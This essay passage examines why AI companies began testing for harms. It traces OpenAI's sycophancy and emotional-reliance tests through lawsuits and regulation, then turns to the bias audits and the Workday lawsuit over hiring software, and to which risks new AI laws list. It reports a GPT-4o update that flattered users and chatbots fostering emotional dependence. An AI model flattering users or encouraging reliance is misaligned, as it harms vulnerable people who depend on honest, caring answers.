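OpenAI's new tests, now routine, score transcripts to check whether the model's answers follow the company's rules, for instance by encouraging a lonely user to see friends. They don't measure whether the user then does so. Finding out whether ChatGPT makes people more dependent would mean following them over time, as the MIT and OpenAI researchers did.

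### Why the tests arrived when they did

The order of events rules out the simplest explanation, that the Raine lawsuit made OpenAI start measuring.

| When | What happened | What OpenAI was measuring or had promised |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases and withdraws the GPT-4o update | User ratings and general behavior; emotional reliance only in research |
| May 2025 | OpenAI explains the failure | Promises sycophancy tests before launches |
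| Early August 2025 | Release of GPT-5 | Says it is working on better tests for distress |
| Late August 2025 | The Raine family sues | Reports less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o; admits safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into chatbots | |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 | Tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies; estimates of users in distress |
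| November 2025 | Seven more suits | Scores on the new tests accompany GPT-5.1 |

The sycophancy tests followed a public failure and came before any of these suits against OpenAI. The company was also working on tests for distress before the Raines sued, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). But Garcia's suit against Character.AI was almost a year old by then, and any chatbot company's lawyers would have read it. The Raine case may have affected how fast OpenAI finished the work and how much it published. The Federal Trade Commission added to the pressure by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they measure and test for harm to children and teenagers.

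The critics' broader claim, that companies act on harms that customers, courts or the press notice, explains these tests much better than customer revenue does. Dependent users add to a chatbot's traffic, and few businesses buying AI models would have asked for a test of emotional reliance. OpenAI's own explanation, that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, also fits much better than revenue. The company may simply have responded to that change.

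The difficulty of measurement seems to matter less here than it did for fairness or lost skills. OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance in April 2025 and had a usable test by October. The company needed clinicians and a set of hard conversations, and could afford both. The earlier obstacle was that nobody had made the research part of the launch decision.

If the staff already knew about a harm, incentives inside the company must be part of the explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to a favorable user trial than to an expert's unease. Its promise to block a launch over such unease was therefore at least as important as the new tests. That promise is harder for outsiders to check than a published score, because a launch delayed over a tester's discomfort might leave no public trace.

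### Bias in hiring software

Employers buy hiring software, but it can harm job applicants. If customer demand were the only reason to test for fairness, few vendors would do it.

US employers have had a legal reason to measure bias in hiring since 1978, when federal guidelines began telling them to compare how often a hiring test selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 210 of 1,000 female applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is usually evidence of adverse impact, even without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer may then have to justify that impact by showing that the test is relevant to the job.

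New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to make or heavily influence hiring decisions. They must get an independent bias audit each year, whether or not they want the information, and publish a summary. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has rarely looked for violations. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the law. When the state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies for a December 2025 report, they found at least 17 possible violations.

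*Mobley v. Workday* could have a larger effect because more money is at stake. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss further claims, which cover disability and California employment law, according to Sunil's *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (2026).

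On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, according to a summary of the filings in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

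Workday's argument about configuration has some merit. The same tool could produce different impact ratios at a bank and a supermarket, because the jobs, the applicants and the settings differ. For the same reason, a single vendor test may not be enough, and somebody has to keep records of which applicants the software scored so that an auditor or a court can compare the groups.

The New York audits do not cover age discrimination, the claim that has gone furthest in the Workday case, because Local Law 144 requires no figures on age or disability. A tool could pass every required calculation for sex and race while ranking older applicants lower, and the audit would not show it. Employers and vendors have reason to measure what the law lists. Private lawsuits can address other harms, but only years later.

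Legal risk can also discourage testing, because a company that finds bias and does nothing has created evidence against itself. Some lawyers will advise a client not to run a test unless the client is prepared to act on the result. Mandatory audits reduce this problem by requiring companies to test. In Connecticut, according to Mills, employers have been unable since October 2026 to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI.

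Private lawsuits also depend less on who is in office than government enforcement does. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal outcomes without proof of intent, but Mobley's case continued. A company employee told Reuel and colleagues that bias had lost priority because of the political climate, but a vendor facing 15,000 claimants can't give it low priority. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and there is no public count of how much testing the case has caused at Workday or its competitors.

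### Which risks the new AI laws list

Local Law 144 covers one use of AI, while newer rules for developers of the most capable models cover many uses but concentrate on disasters. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk.

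| Harm | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Must assess | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Must assess | Listed, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | As in California |
| Loss of control over a model | Must assess | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Must assess | Not listed | Not listed |
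| Damage to public mental health | Must consider | Not listed | Not listed |
| Discrimination | Must consider | Not listed | Not listed |
| Loss of skills | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

"Must consider" is a much weaker duty than "must assess". Under the EU code, a developer must always analyze the four risks in the upper rows. It must also consider a longer list of possible risks, including threats to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, but it decides which are serious enough for a full assessment. A developer could reasonably put emotional reliance under public mental health, or conclude that the risk does not reach the code's threshold. The manipulation category was written with influence campaigns in mind and is a poor fit for a chatbot that flatters individual lonely users.

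California's threshold excludes such harms almost completely. The state defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The 33 lawsuits in San Francisco concern different people who used ChatGPT at different times, so they would not count as a single incident even if every family won and there were ten times as many cases.

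For the risks at the top of the table, the law mostly followed what companies were already doing. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, almost two years before California passed SB 53, and was already testing for dangerous biological and cyber abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so it does more to make existing tests harder to abandon than to create new ones. OpenAI also relied on its own framework when it slowed down over Astra's cyber abilities. Researchers seem to have worried about these risks before customers or legislators did, which is hard to explain by commerce or liability.

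A separate law, California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give the public regular figures from many companies, not just the one that chose to publish. But referral counts don't directly measure harm. An operator could raise its count by showing a helpline to everyone who mentions a bad day, and a low count might mean either that the product is safe or that it often fails to detect suicidal thoughts.

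### Harms that stayed out of the news

Sycophancy and hiring bias are easy to trace because people complained, sued or passed laws about them. A harm that a company caught in time leaves much less evidence. If an engineer at OpenAI stopped the release of an even more flattering model in 2024, there would have been no angry users, withdrawal or blog post. Public cases therefore overrepresent failures, which may make lawsuits and scandals look more necessary than they are. These cases can show that outside pressure sometimes comes before measurement, but not how often companies measure a harm without it.

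A better way to check whether legal risk makes companies measure a harm would be to pick one that has only just become a legal risk and see what companies do next. Harm to critical thinking is a good candidate. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states include it among their examples in the October 2026 complaints. Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost nothing about lost skills in companies' model documents up to 2025, none of the three sets of rules in the table lists the harm, and few customers are asking for a test of it. If developers start publishing such tests over the next year or two, liability will be a more likely reason than demand. If the states win and developers still don't publish tests, the better explanation will probably be that it is hard to follow people for long enough to measure a lost skill.
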